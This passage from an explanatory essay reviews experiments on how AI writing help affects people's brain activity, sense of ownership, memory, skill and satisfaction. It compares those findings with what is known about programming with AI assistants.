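*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widely discussed writing experiment. Fifty-four participants each wrote three short essays over several months while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. One group used only ChatGPT, another used only a search engine, and a third used no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest links between signals from different parts of the brain, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had the most trouble quoting from them.

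Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker links between brain regions than people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a possible lasting harm, which they call cognitive debt.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, give several reasons to be cautious:

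- The sample was small. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect. That figure assumes a 95% chance of detecting it, which is stricter than the usual 80%, but 54 is still few, and 18 is far fewer.
- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings and did not explain clearly how they had chosen them or corrected for their number.
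- A weaker link between signals doesn't necessarily mean less thought. It could also reflect a change of strategy or a shift of attention.
- In the fourth session, people wrote about a topic they had already covered, so familiarity could have affected the results.

Kosmyna said that the study can't show whether habitual use changes how people think, and that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. Her comments appeared in a *Nature* article that Scientific American republished as *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

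The findings on ownership and quoting are easier to interpret, but their implications are also modest. People naturally feel less like the author of a text they didn't write, and that feeling may be accurate. Quoting a sentence tests memory for wording, not whether the writer understood the argument. The search engine group could quote their essays about as well as the group without tools, so outside help alone did not weaken memory.

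Feeling more ownership of an essay also didn't always mean enjoying the work more. According to Stanković and colleagues, the people who wrote without tools were less satisfied with their first essay than the other groups were. Their satisfaction rose over the sessions but never reached that of the search engine group.

### Learning more with less effort

Other experiments tested writing skill directly, and their results are more favourable to AI than those of the Trio experiment. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), Lira, Rogers and colleagues taught online participants five principles of good professional writing, such as using fewer words. Participants then practised by improving a badly written cover letter, some with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles. Afterwards, everyone improved a different letter without AI.

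People who had practised with AI did better than every comparison group. The advantages are in standard deviations, and the first two rows come from an experiment with 2,238 people, the others from one with 2,997:

| Comparison group | Advantage of practising with AI | Advantage a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Practised alone | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Did not practise | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Revised with Google Search | 0.46 | – |
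| Revised with feedback from professional editors | 0.20 | – |

In the first experiment, the AI group learned more with less effort, pressing only about a quarter as many keys as those who practised alone, but they thought they had learned about as much as the others. Developers in METR's 2025 trial made the opposite mistake, believing that AI had saved them time when it had not.

The size of the gain depends on who judges the letters. The scores came from GPT-4o, which rated how well each letter followed the five principles that the AI tool had applied. Human readers were asked which of two letters would make them more likely to offer an interview. They chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time. They saw no difference between letters from the AI group and letters from people who had worked with editors.

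In a further experiment, participants who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as those who had used the tool, so seeing a good example seems to have been enough to produce the gain. Lira and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in programming, because a finished program often doesn't show how someone arrived at it.

Results are more mixed for longer pieces of writing. Contractor and Reyes asked their students to write a second essay on the same topic a week after the first, this time without AI. Students who had used AI for the first essay scored about 0.4 points out of 10 higher on both clarity and keeping to the question. The gain in overall quality was smaller and could be due to chance. Students who had used AI mainly to draft their first essay lost the improvement in quality once they wrote alone, though they had chosen to use it that way rather than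 being assigned to.

In an experiment with 117 people, summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned, how well they could apply it elsewhere, or their intrinsic motivation (the wish to do something for its own sake). People using ChatGPT monitored their own work less.

### Help that feels unhelpful

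People don't always like the assistance that improves their work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 knowledge workers write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, some got extra panels that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote anything.

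The people with the panels wrote better briefs, but they found the work more mentally demanding and the AI less helpful. They also wrote better second briefs after the panels were removed, apparently because they had learned to give the AI clearer instructions. There was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. Everyone used AI for both briefs, so the experiment can't show whether anyone got better at writing without it.

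This result suggests that satisfaction surveys may mislead in programming too. A coding agent that made a developer say what an empty shop should display before it changed the page count might produce better code but get a worse rating, and a company that chose its tools by popularity would then choose the wrong one.

### How far the comparison with programming goes

The findings on ownership and memory are the most consistent. The first-year students who programmed with ChatGPT also regarded less of their work as their own and recalled less of it. Oertel and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Their participants relied on memory to recognise faults planted in their code, and they recognised fewer in code they had produced with AI. Different researchers found this pattern in essays and in two programming languages, so it probably doesn't depend on the details of one experiment.

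The results on enjoyment are also compatible, if enjoyment depends on the task as much as on the tool. The press releases in Noy and Zhang's experiment resemble documentation, which many developers are glad to hand over. The stories are closer to code that a developer sees as her own work. People enjoyed getting help with the press releases and seem to have disliked only approving the stories. However, no experiment has compared the two kinds of task with the same people and tool.

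The results on skill differ more, possibly because developers can run their code to find mistakes. A developer who gets the page count wrong can open the shop and see the empty page, and Python often shows which line failed. Writers can't test a cover letter this way. In Lira and colleagues' first experiment, people who practised alone got only one suggested improvement, at the end, and a day later they wrote no better than people who hadn't practised. The AI tool gave writers examples of good work that they would otherwise have lacked, whereas the assistant removed errors that developers learning Trio might have learned from. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly.

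Developers can also test an agent's code and accept it without reading it, whereas writers have to read a draft to judge it. Having to read drafts should keep writers in touch with their work, but Noy and Zhang's participants spent so little time on ChatGPT's drafts that many may have barely read them. Developers have to read documentation to check it too, because tests won't catch a wrong sentence.

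A personal voice matters much more in prose than in code. In a shared program with team conventions, similarity is often an advantage. Lawson uses agents for code but keeps AI out of his blog. In Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, students' stories resembled one another more when they used AI, and most of all when ChatGPT supplied the ideas. One student who had planned the story said the AI's draft "just didn't have my voice". Contractor and Reyes found no such convergence in their students' essays, so the effect may depend on the task.

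The writing tasks in these experiments involve nothing much like maintaining code. An essay or cover letter is finished once its writer hands it in, so it matters little if she can't quote it afterwards. But the developer who fixed the shop's page count may have to change that code again next year, or explain to a colleague why it works as it does.
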